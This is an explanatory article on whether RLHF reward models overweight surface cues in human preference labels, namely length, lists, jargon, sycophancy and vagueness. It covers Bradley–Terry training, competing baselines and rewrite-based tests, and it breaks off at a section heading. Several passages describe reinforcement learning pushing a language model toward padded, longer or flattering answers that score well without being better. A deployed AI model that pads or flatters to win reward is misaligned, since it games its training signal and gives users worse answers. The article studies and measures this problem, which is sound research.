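# Do Reward Models Exaggerate Length and Other Surface Cues in Human Preference Labels?

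## What is a reward model, and how does it learn from comparisons?

A reward model, usually a fine-tuned language model, takes a prompt and an answer and gives a single score meant to predict how much people will like the answer. Developers train reward models because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a kind reply or a good poem, is hard to define, but most people can read two replies and pick one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a training signal. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists it as one of several training stages, alongside supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. He says RLHF mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

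A surface cue is a property of an answer, such as its length, bulleted lists or emoji, that is easy to detect and may correlate with people's preferences without being what makes the answer good. Labelers slightly favor longer or better-formatted answers, and the reward models trained on their choices often appear to favor them much more. A slight preference could grow at several points in training, so explaining this gap requires looking at how training works.

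### The three steps

Most later work follows the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on answers that hired labelers had written to about 13,000 prompts. This starting model can already respond to requests, and the three steps of RLHF then adjust it.

The first step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking which one a person preferred. To gather pairs quickly, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs.

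The second step is to train the reward model. Engineers take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number. They then train the whole network so that the preferred answer in each pair gets the higher number.

In the third step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

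No person reads the answers during the third step. The reward model scores them instead, over 256,000 training episodes of one answer each. If it scores long answers slightly too high, training steadily pushes the language model to write longer ones.

### From two scores to a probability

The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which people have long used to rank sports teams. Each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B becomes

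$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the difference $r_A - r_B$ is the margin. A margin of 0 means A has a 50% chance of being preferred, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 3 means 95%.

Training chooses the network's parameters so that the labels in the data are as probable as possible. For one pair, the quantity to minimize is

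$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The margin is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 69%. The loss is 0.37 if the labeler picked A and 1.17 if the labeler picked B. The slope of the loss determines how strongly training pushes the scores, and its size equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. A label for A therefore pushes A's score up and B's score down with a strength of 0.31. A label for B pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.69, because the model gave that outcome a lower probability. If training could move the scores directly by 0.31, a label for A would bring them to 1.51 and 0.09 and raise the predicted chance to 81%.

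Over many pairs, these pushes balance out. If 100 pairs look alike to the model and the A-like answer wins 69 of them, then at a margin of 0.8 the 69 pushes of 0.31 in one direction cancel the 31 pushes of 0.69 in the other, and the margin stays at 0.8. In the ideal case, the margin ends up at the logarithm of the odds in the labels. An answer type that wins 55.7% of its comparisons gets a margin of about 0.23 if nothing else distinguishes the pairs. A reward model that fits its data this way reproduces a slight preference without exaggerating it.

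Real training departs from the ideal case, partly because no one can fit each answer's score separately. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with public chatbot rankings, which use the same formula. One such ranking had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, or more than 26,000 per chatbot, which is ample for estimating 130 scores. In the usual preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison. Datasets in which annotators rank several answers, like that of Ouyang and colleagues, still give only a few comparisons per answer. The reward model therefore has to predict scores from features of the text, which are also its only basis for scoring new answers. Training on one pair changes parameters that also determine the scores of other texts. If the winning answer was long as well as accurate,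 training may partly teach the model to reward length.

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would change nothing either. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning alone, and an answer that scores 3 on a cooking question is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on a coding question. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, shifting the scores so that the answers written by their labelers averaged 0. Claims about what a reward model favors are safest when they compare answers to the same prompt.

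### What the labels leave out

The label used in the loss omits much of the labeler's judgment. Labelers often grade how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers usually keep only which answer won, a so-called hard label. Lambert reports that attempts to use preference strength have not become standard. Meta's Llama 2 used a loss that required a larger margin for stronger preferences, but the Llama 3 team removed the margin term after seeing diminishing gains. Developers often discard ties too, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

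WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answers questions using a web browser, is a partial exception. Its labelers chose among five options, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) merged "much better" with "better", discarding how strongly labelers preferred an answer, but they kept the ties and trained on them with a label of 50% for each side. A 50% label pulls the margin toward zero, whereas a hard label always pushes it toward the preferred answer, even when the model is already 99% sure.

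Labelers also disagree with each other. Any two of Ouyang and colleagues' training labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and the WebGPT labelers on 73%, counting it as half an agreement when one labeler picked a text and the other called a tie. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, noted that the comparisons lack an unambiguous right answer, especially when the two texts are similar.

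Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but much of it seems to be taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two public datasets whose earlier releases had given only the combined label. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and format in 20% and 32%. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and reasonable people will split over the two answers, which ran to 356 words and 53 words. Agreement among the three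 researchers who did the sorting was only moderate, but annotators clearly disagree about length and layout, even though they lean toward them on average.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot easily represent such a split. Sun and colleagues list the assumptions needed to derive it: every answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and picks the answer with the higher total, and the difference between an annotator's biases toward the two answers follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. Under those assumptions, a divided vote implies that the two answers are close in value. The model should therefore give a margin near zero both to a pair of nearly identical answers and to a pair that divides annotators who prefer detail from those who prefer brevity.

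In practice, reward models can be about as confident on pairs that divide annotators as on pairs with a clear winner. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on majority votes and measured the average probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher. On MultiPref, this was 79% where annotators agreed on a winner and 66% where most called a tie. Where annotators disagreed about the winner, the predictions looked much like those for agreed pairs. The measure cannot fall below 50%, so random error alone would raise the figure for ties. This does not explain the similarity between divided and agreed pairs, since the same measure applies to both. Training on every individual vote made the models less confident overall (67% on agreed pairs), but they still did not distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones.

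### Putting the score to work

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, for the third step. PPO samples answers from the model being trained, then makes the words in answers that scored better than expected more likely and the words in the other answers less likely. It also limits how much each update can change the model.

Left alone, this process would drift toward odd texts that happen to score well. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the language model receives

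$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model. An answer that has become much more likely than it was under the starting model pays a price. With the value Ouyang and colleagues used, $\beta = 0.02$, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses about 0.09 points of reward. The penalty makes no distinction between good changes and bad ones. It keeps the language model near its starting point, including its starting length, and a large enough gain in score will still pay for a move.

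A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a language model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes it as a mild form of optimization that needs no training. In the WebGPT experiments, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same starting model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning to those same single answers 58% of the time.

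Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The change in an answer's log-probability relative to the starting model serves as the score. Because DPO uses the same loss, it may have the same problem with cues. In one small test on the WebGPT data, it lengthened the average answer from 100 to 164 tokens (words or pieces of words).

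### A slight lean and a strong correlation

That test comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of answer length in RLHF that also provides the contrast behind the question of exaggeration. In the WebGPT comparisons, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Some of that advantage may be deserved. WebGPT's labelers were told to give credit for additional helpful information and to mark answers down for irrelevant information, both of which make an answer longer.

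Singhal and colleagues trained a standard reward model on these comparisons, sampled eight answers to each prompt, and computed the correlation between an answer's score and its length. The average correlation was 0.72, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that score and length rise together in a perfect straight line.

These two numbers cannot show that training turned a small preference for length into a large one, because they measure different things. The 55.7% is how often people chose the longer answer. The 0.72 is the correlation between score and length, which doesn't measure how many points an extra sentence adds. If a reward model's score rose by a tiny fixed amount per word and depended on nothing else, its correlation with length would be 1, yet it could give the longer answer a 56% chance on average, just as the labels do. A correlation depends on how much length affects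 the score relative to everything else, so it can be high because the model rewards length heavily or because it has learned little besides length. The two numbers also come from different sets of answers. The 55.7% comes from pairs that OpenAI's labelers judged, written by a mixture of OpenAI models, while the 0.72 comes from fresh samples that no labeler saw.

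## How can we tell whether a reward model exaggerates a cue?

A reward model exaggerates length only if it favors long answers more than it should, so any test needs a standard for how much it should favor them. Researchers have used at least three standards, often without naming them, and the same reward model can look fine by one and badly biased by another.

### Three baselines

The label baseline is the cue's association with the labels in natural pairs, which are pairs of answers that nobody edited for a test. For length it is usually modest. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer wins 59.6% of the time in a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes supply the labels, and 63.1% of the time in RLCD, whose makers prompted a language model to write one better and one worse answer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) finds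 that winners are generally longer than losers across 14 widely used preference datasets. The gap can be tiny. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, the average winner has 956 characters and the average loser has 940. For other cues, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of a popular family of open reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for technical jargon.

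The label baseline mixes the cue with everything that tends to accompany it. Longer answers, for example, often contain more information, and people may be choosing the information. The isolated-cue baseline avoids this problem by showing people two answers that differ only in the cue and recording which they choose. Some theoretical work takes this baseline to be 50%. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes that changing a spurious feature alone doesn't change people's preferences. That may be wrong for length. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) cites evidence that people often prefer a longer answer even when the content is the same. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether reward scores should have zero correlation with length, since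 users sometimes ask for detail.

A reward model also has less information than a labeler, who may have looked up a fact that the model cannot check. The best-predictor baseline is how much the most accurate possible predictor would use the cue, given what the reward model can detect in the text. This baseline follows from a result in Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026). *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss is equivalent to minimizing the average KL divergence, across pairs, between the rate at which people prefer an answer and the rate the model predicts. The best-fitting model therefore reproduces people's rates if some scoring function can, and otherwise matches them as closely as possible. For pairs that look alike to the model, the closest match is their average rate.

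Suppose that labelers care only about whether an answer gives the right date for a battle, and that longer answers give it more often, so the longer answer wins 55.7% of natural pairs. Labelers would be indifferent between a short answer and the same answer padded with filler, so the isolated-cue baseline is 50%. A reward model that can check dates doesn't need length, but one that can't should predict 55.7% for the longer answer in natural pairs, because length is the best evidence it has. If it also predicts 55.7% for a padded answer over the original, it exceeds the isolated-cue baseline but matches the other two baselines. This would still cause trouble in reinforcement learning, because padding an answer is easier than getting the date right.

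### Counting choices

Length agreement is a count over N labeled pairs, where $y_i^+$ is the preferred answer, $y_i^-$ the rejected one, and $\ell$ the length:

$$\text{length agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\ell(y_i^+) > \ell(y_i^-)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Length agreement is therefore the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer answer. It describes only the labels, and a five-word gap counts as much as a 300-word gap.

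Skew is a similar count for a reward model. Testers build pairs in which answer $R'_i$ has more of the cue than $R_i$ and is otherwise as similar as possible, then count how often $R'_i$ gets the higher score:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[r(R'_i) > r(R_i)\right].$$

Bharadwaj and colleagues compare a model's skew with an isolated-cue baseline, the human skew on the same kind of pairs, and hold that the two should be close. For each of five cues, they collected human choices on 100 pairs, taking the majority vote of three people on each pair. With 100 pairs, a human skew near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so only large gaps between the model and people are informative.

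They also report a "miscalibration rate", the share of pairs on which the model's pick differs from the majority's:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\,\mathbb{1}\left[r(R'_i) > r(R_i)\right] - \mathbb{1}\left[\text{majority picks } R'_i\right]\Big|.$$

The name is misleading because this formula counts disagreements, whereas in statistics a predictor is calibrated if the events it gives a 60% probability happen 60% of the time. Like skew, the formula uses only the sign of the margin, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 5.

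### Correlations and slopes

The length correlation of Singhal and colleagues averages, over N prompts, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between score and length among the answers sampled for each prompt:

$$\text{length correlation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{corr}_{j}\big(r(x_i,y_{ij}),\ \ell(y_{ij})\big).$$

Suppose the score is the sum of a part that rises linearly with length and a part unrelated to length. If these parts have standard deviations $s_\ell$ and $s_q$ among the answers to a prompt, the correlation is

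$$\frac{s_\ell}{\sqrt{s_\ell^2 + s_q^2}}.$$

The WebGPT correlation of 0.72 requires $s_\ell$ to be about 1.04 times $s_q$, but both could be around 0.2 points or around 2. Doubling every score leaves the correlation unchanged but raises the predicted probability for a pair whose margin was 1 from 73% to 88%.

The results from the three datasets are consistent with this reading. WebGPT has the weakest length agreement but the strongest length correlation, at 0.72 compared with 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. Its reward model was also the least accurate, at 61.5% compared with 70% and 80% for the other two, and it beat the rule of always picking the longer answer by only about six points. A model that has learned little besides length would show this pattern even if it gave length no more weight than the labels justify.

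Some studies treat the whole relation between score and length as bias, including any preference for length that the labels support. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots the scores of 4,000 answers from a starting model against their lengths and takes the strong correlation as a departure from what people want. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) models the score as a sound reward plus a bias that depends only on length, and estimates the bias from the average score of answers of similar length.

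A regression slope has the units that a correlation lacks. One can fit the log-odds of the label and the reward model's margin to the same length gap $\Delta\ell$ between two answers:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{label favors A})}{P(\text{label favors B})} = a\,\Delta\ell + \ldots, \qquad r_A - r_B = b\,\Delta\ell + \ldots$$

If $b$ is larger than $a$, the reward model gives more credit for an extra hundred words than the labels do. The comparison is valid only if both regressions cover the same pairs and include the same additional variables. Bharadwaj and colleagues make a similar comparison by correlating the difference in a cue with people's choices on edited pairs, the reward model's choices on edited pairs, and the labels of natural pairs. They again use only which answer the model picks, not the size of the margin.

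Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examine how cues relate to a reward model's success. They trained a small reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two preference datasets, so that every pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. They then measured the average probability the model gave to the answer people had chosen, separately for seen and unseen pairs, and fitted these probabilities to 84 features of the answers, plus information about the raters and the chatbots. Length and complexity mattered more on unseen pairs, which the researchers describe as overgeneralizing a simple heuristic, though they note that these associations do not establish causes. But even a perfectly calibrated model that had learned only that people prefer the longer answer 55.7% of the time would do better when the longer answer won, giving the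 winner a probability of 55.7% in those pairs and 44.3% in the others. The contrast between seen and unseen pairs suggests that the model memorizes exceptions to the length rule in its training data, but it does not show that the rule is too strong.

### Rewriting an answer, and then rewriting it back

To isolate one cue, a tester would like two copies of an answer that differ in nothing else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity of interest as an average treatment effect, a term from causal statistics:

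$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\big].$$

Here $y(1)$ is the answer with the cue and $y(0)$ is the same answer without it. The naive estimate compares the average score of answers that have the cue with that of answers that lack it, so it includes the effects of everything that accompanies the cue. A better estimate uses a language model to write the missing version of each answer, with instructions to change only the cue. But GPT-4o, the rewriter in these experiments, also made other changes, such as fixing typos, so comparing an original with its rewrite measures the combined effect of the cue and those changes.

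RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) has the language model rewrite the answer a second time, to restore the cue, and compares the two rewrites. Both have been through the cleanup. If $\text{Re}(y,1)$ is a rewrite with the cue and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ a rewrite without it, the estimate for an answer that originally had the cue is

$$\delta = r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

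and for an answer that lacked it,

$$\delta = r\big(\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

The average over all answers estimates the ATE.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a cue that should not affect the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One of these, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. Its first rewrite started with a consonant and its second with a vowel again, but both had no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite wrongly suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed near it. In another test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier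 and resampled the reviews so that length correlated more and more strongly with positive sentiment. The naive estimate of length's effect grew with this artificial correlation, but RATE's did not.

The proof that RATE works assumes that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the cue's effect. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because the rewriter has to drop material to shorten an answer and invent material to lengthen it again. Whether the new material is padding or useful detail depends on the instructions, and Reber and colleagues accept that a different instruction changes which attribute the method measures. They also say that judging the quality of the rewrites is ultimately subjective.

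On several leading open reward models, RATE found much smaller length effects than the naive method did, and its researchers suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. RATE measures how far a score moves but provides no human baseline for how far it should move. Bharadwaj and colleagues supplied one by showing people pairs that they had made with RATE's double rewriting. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids the need for human preferences by using questions with known answers. An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer over an incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is long or short.

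### Why a good fit reproduces the labels' average

The training loss itself limits how much a reward model can exaggerate. Suppose that a cue $z$ enters the score linearly, with weight $w$, alongside any number of other terms. For training pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the difference in the cue between answers A and B, let $p_i = \sigma(r_{A_i} - r_{B_i})$ be the predicted probability that a person prefers A, and let $t_i$ be 1 if the labeler preferred A and 0 otherwise. If $L$ is the loss summed over all training pairs, its slope with respect to a pair's margin is $p_i - t_i$, and raising $w$ by one unit raises the margin by $d_i$. By the chain rule,

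$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_i (p_i - t_i)\, d_i.$$

At the optimum this slope is zero, which means that

$$\sum_i p_i\, d_i = \sum_i t_i\, d_i.$$

For a cue that an answer either has or lacks, let A be the answer that has it. Then $d_i$ is 1 in pairs where the answers differ on the cue and 0 in the rest, so the predicted probabilities that A wins the differing pairs must add up to the number A won. If answers with lists win 65.5% of such pairs in the training data, the fitted model's average predicted probability for the list answer is also 65.5%. For length in characters, the model reproduces the average gap between winner and loser. If someone fitted such a model to Anthropic's dialogues and drew new winners at random from its predicted probabilities, they would be longer than the losers by the same 16 characters on average. This moment-matching condition holds whatever else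 the model has learned about the answers.

Statisticians know the condition from sports rankings. According to *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Stephen Fienberg showed in 1979 that fitting the Bradley–Terry model requires each team's expected number of wins to equal its observed number. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists this "retrodictive criterion" as one possible starting point for deriving the model. When scores are linear in the features, DPO reduces to logistic regression on the differences between answers, and Moya and colleagues obtain the same kind of gradient for it.

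A neural reward model need not be linear in length, but its last layer is linear in the network's internal values. The condition therefore extends to any cue that can be written as a weighted sum of those values, as long as training brings the last layer to its optimum.

### A calibrated model that looks biased

Suppose every WebGPT pair has one long and one short answer, and a reward model can detect only which is longer. At the optimum, its margin for the longer answer is $\ln(0.557/0.443) \approx 0.23$ points, which corresponds to a 55.7% win rate. This model is perfectly calibrated and does not exaggerate length, but it picks the longer answer every time because its margin is always positive. The table shows what several measures give for the labels and for the model. The row on majorities assumes that three people judge each pair independently, each with a 55.7% chance of choosing the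 longer answer.

| Measure | People | Calibrated length-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of preferring the longer answer | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| Share of pairs in which the longer answer is the pick | 55.7% | 100% |
| Correlation between the pick and which answer is longer | 0.11 | 1 |
| Length correlation among sampled answers | – | 1 |
| Longer answer wins a majority of three people | 58.5% | – |
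| Disagreement with that majority | – | 41.5% |

Only the first row would show that the model is faithful to its labels. The length correlations of Singhal and colleagues, the plot in *Loose lips sink ships*, and the skew, miscalibration rate and choice correlations of Bharadwaj and colleagues could all make such a model look as if it had an inflated weight on length. People often choose the shorter answer, partly because they differ and partly because they judge inconsistently, but a reward model that favors the longer answer by a margin of 0.23 always picks the longer one. Regression has the same problem if it uses the model's picks instead of its margins, because every pick is the longer answer and the fitted logistic slope grows without limit.

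Counting picks can also hide reliance on length. Suppose the model detects a second feature worth 2 points, which favors the longer answer in half the pairs and the shorter answer in the other half. For the average predicted probability that the longer answer wins to stay at 55.7%, length must now be worth 0.53 points instead of 0.23. The longer answer's margin is then 2.53 in half the pairs and −1.47 in the rest, so the model picks it exactly half the time. The model is still calibrated, although its weight on length has more than doubled and its picks show no preference for length. The weight alone is therefore no better evidence of exaggeration than a count of picks, unless the labels' slope comes from a regression that includes the same second feature.

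### Where real exaggeration could enter

When a reward model is trained to its optimum, its predicted probabilities on the training pairs reproduce the cue's average association with the human labels. Exaggeration can therefore arise only if training stops short of the optimum, the model is tested on other pairs, or we measure something other than its predicted probabilities. Converting the probabilities into picks, as above, is the simplest of these departures.

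Training may also stop before the optimum. Moya and colleagues show that at the start of training, each feature's weight changes in proportion to its average difference between preferred and rejected responses. A cue that differs consistently between them starts gaining weight immediately, and may gain weight that should go to aspects of quality the network learns later.

Training may instead go on so long that the network memorizes its training labels and predicts each of them with near certainty. It then satisfies the moment-matching condition trivially, since $p_i$ is almost equal to $t_i$ for every training pair, and any exaggeration appears only on new pairs. If memorizing has raised the margin for length from 0.23 to 1, the model gives the longer answer a 73% chance of being chosen in new pairs, where people choose it 55.7% of the time.

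A reward model that fits its training data perfectly can still be wrong on new data. Suppose the training pairs differ by about 50 words, and the model has learned that 50 extra words are worth 0.23 points. If its reward is linear in length, 300 extra words are worth 1.37 points, and the model predicts that people choose the longer answer 80% of the time. The training data can't confirm or contradict that prediction because its pairs don't differ that much in length.

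The largest effect may come from training the language model. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result of reinforcement learning multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a common constant. At the $\beta = 0.04$ used by Singhal and colleagues, an advantage of 0.23 points multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 300, so a model that started out writing long and short answers equally often would end up writing long ones 99.7% of the time. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the calculation shows that the language model can greatly exaggerate a slight preference even when the reward model reproduces it exactly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier experiments, says that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight length skew in preference data, but that claim covers the whole process and does not show how much the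 reward model contributes.

### A fair test

A fair test against the label baseline uses natural pairs from the same source as the training data that the reward model has not trained on. All pairs that share a prompt belong on the same side of the split, and preferably all judgments by the same person, which is how Verhoeven and colleagues divided their data. The tester groups the held-out pairs by how much longer one answer is than the other. For each group $g$, the exaggeration is

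$$E_g = \text{average of } \sigma(r_{\text{longer}} - r_{\text{shorter}}) \;-\; \text{share of labels for the longer answer}.$$

A value of +5 percentage points means the model overestimates the longer answer's chances by five points. With 1,000 pairs in a group, the share of labels favoring the longer answer has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so we could distinguish a five-point gap from sampling noise but not a two-point gap.

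To test for exaggeration, we have to group answer pairs without using the human labels. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces Arena-StyleConflict, a benchmark of natural pairs from public votes on chatbot answers. In each pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the other answer. This is a reasonable test of whether a reward model detects anything besides style. However, a calibrated length-only model would get every pair wrong, so a low score does not show exaggeration. Also keeping the pairs in which the longer answer won would make the same data a fair test of exaggeration.

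A regression on the same held-out pairs can separate exaggeration of length from general overconfidence. The tester fits the log-odds of the label to the reward model's margin and the length gap together:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{label favors A})}{P(\text{label favors B})} = a\,(r_A - r_B) + b\,(\ell_A - \ell_B).$$

A calibrated model gives $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. If $a$ is below 1 and $b$ is zero, all of the model's margins are too large, whatever they are based on. If $b$ is negative, the score gives length too much weight relative to the other information in it. This only partly tests the best-predictor baseline, because the network may represent aspects of quality that its final score leaves out. Refitting the last layer on fresh pairs would show how much of that information the score could have used.

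For natural pairs, the appropriate comparison is between the model's average predicted probability for the answer with more of the cue and the share of individual votes that answer receives, counting a tie as half a vote. Natural pairs can't show how people respond to the cue alone, because that requires edited answers and people to judge them.

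## Do reward models favor length, jargon, lists and emoji more than people do?

Bharadwaj and colleagues recorded the choices of people and reward models on the same edited pairs for five cues. The reward models chose longer, vaguer and more technical answers much more often than people did. They chose answers with lists as often as people did, and flattering answers slightly less often.

### Five cues on rewritten answers

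Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (validating the user's opinion) and vagueness (mentioning many aspects of a topic without detail on any). For each cue, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then used RATE's double rewriting to turn every answer into a pair. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers. The sycophancy questions all expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions asked about research on language processing, where a good answer needs specifics.

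Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. For four of the cues, the judges were paid participants recruited online through Prolific. The vagueness pairs required expert knowledge, so three of the researchers judged them. Dropping ties and three-way splits left 85 to 98 pairs per cue. The researchers then scored these pairs with four open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection of 80,000 pairs. The table shows averages across the four models.

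| Cue | People choose the answer with more of it | Reward models choose it | Models disagree with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | roughly 12–20% | about 61% | over 50% |
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less | 40.6% |

Two entries are inferred from averages over all five cues. The human rate for vagueness is inferred from the average gap of 20.5 points between people's and models' choices, and the disagreement for length from the average disagreement of 39.4%.

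Length is the clearest case of reward models favoring a feature more than people do. People preferred the longer version about 34% of the time, and the models preferred it 60% of the time. This 26-point gap is more than three times its sampling error of about 7 points. Counting picks instead of probabilities is unlikely to explain the gap, because that usually moves a rate further from 50%, not across it. On these pairs, the models reversed the human preference rather than exaggerating it.

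For jargon, by contrast, the models showed almost no preference, while people chose the plain version four times in five. So the models don't favor jargon, but they tolerate it far more than people do.

The average disagreement of 39.4% is a poor measure of exaggeration because it also counts disputes about individual pairs. For sycophancy, people and models chose the flattering answer at similar rates, yet they picked different answers on 40.6% of the pairs, where random choices would differ on 50%. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human labels. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on only 14 of 89 length pairs and 19 of 85 sycophancy pairs, whereas three people choosing at random between two answers would agree a quarter of the time. The judges could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer, so they were not necessarily less consistent than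 chance. Still, three new judges could easily reverse many of these majorities. The 20.5-point gap in choice rates is less sensitive to this noise and comes closer to measuring whether models favor a cue more than people do.

### What the correlations support

On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a cue and the choices, averaged over the five cues, was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People leaned slightly away from the cues and the model leaned toward them, so the model's preference is not a stronger version of the human one, even though its correlation is three times as large in magnitude.

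The consistency of a reward model's picks could explain the gap between 0.36 and 0.12, but not a change from negative to positive, so the sign is more informative. The averages also mix cues that people liked, such as structure, with cues they disliked.

For length alone, the correlation was −0.09 for people and 0.67 for the model. The correlation for people seems too weak, given that they rejected the longer answer two times in three. This may be because the correlation tracks the size of the length gap, and people preferred the shorter answer whether the gap was small or large, while the model switched to the longer one as the gap grew. Length was about as weakly correlated with the labels in 2,500 natural pairs from the training data. The model therefore seems to exaggerate length relative to both the label baseline and the isolated-cue baseline, although the natural and rewritten pairs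 are different texts.

### What else the rewriting changed

These results come from fewer than 100 synthetic pairs per cue, and GPT-4o could not always change one thing at a time. For length, it was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which is nearly impossible. In the sample pair, the short answer is that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds details such as 30 minutes of exercise a day, resistance training and the stress hormone cortisol. A reward model that favors detail would prefer the long answer even if it gave length no weight.

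The sample pair for vagueness has a worse problem, because the specific answer is in paragraphs and the vague one is a bulleted list under headings. Since the models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. The human judgments have a weakness too, because the researchers who judged these pairs knew what they were testing.

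For the jargon comparison, GPT-4o wrote one version for technically proficient readers and another for non-experts, and members of the general public chose between them. Specialists might have chosen differently. None of these problems is likely to eliminate gaps of 26 points or more, but they make the exact sizes unreliable.

### Structure shows why the baseline matters

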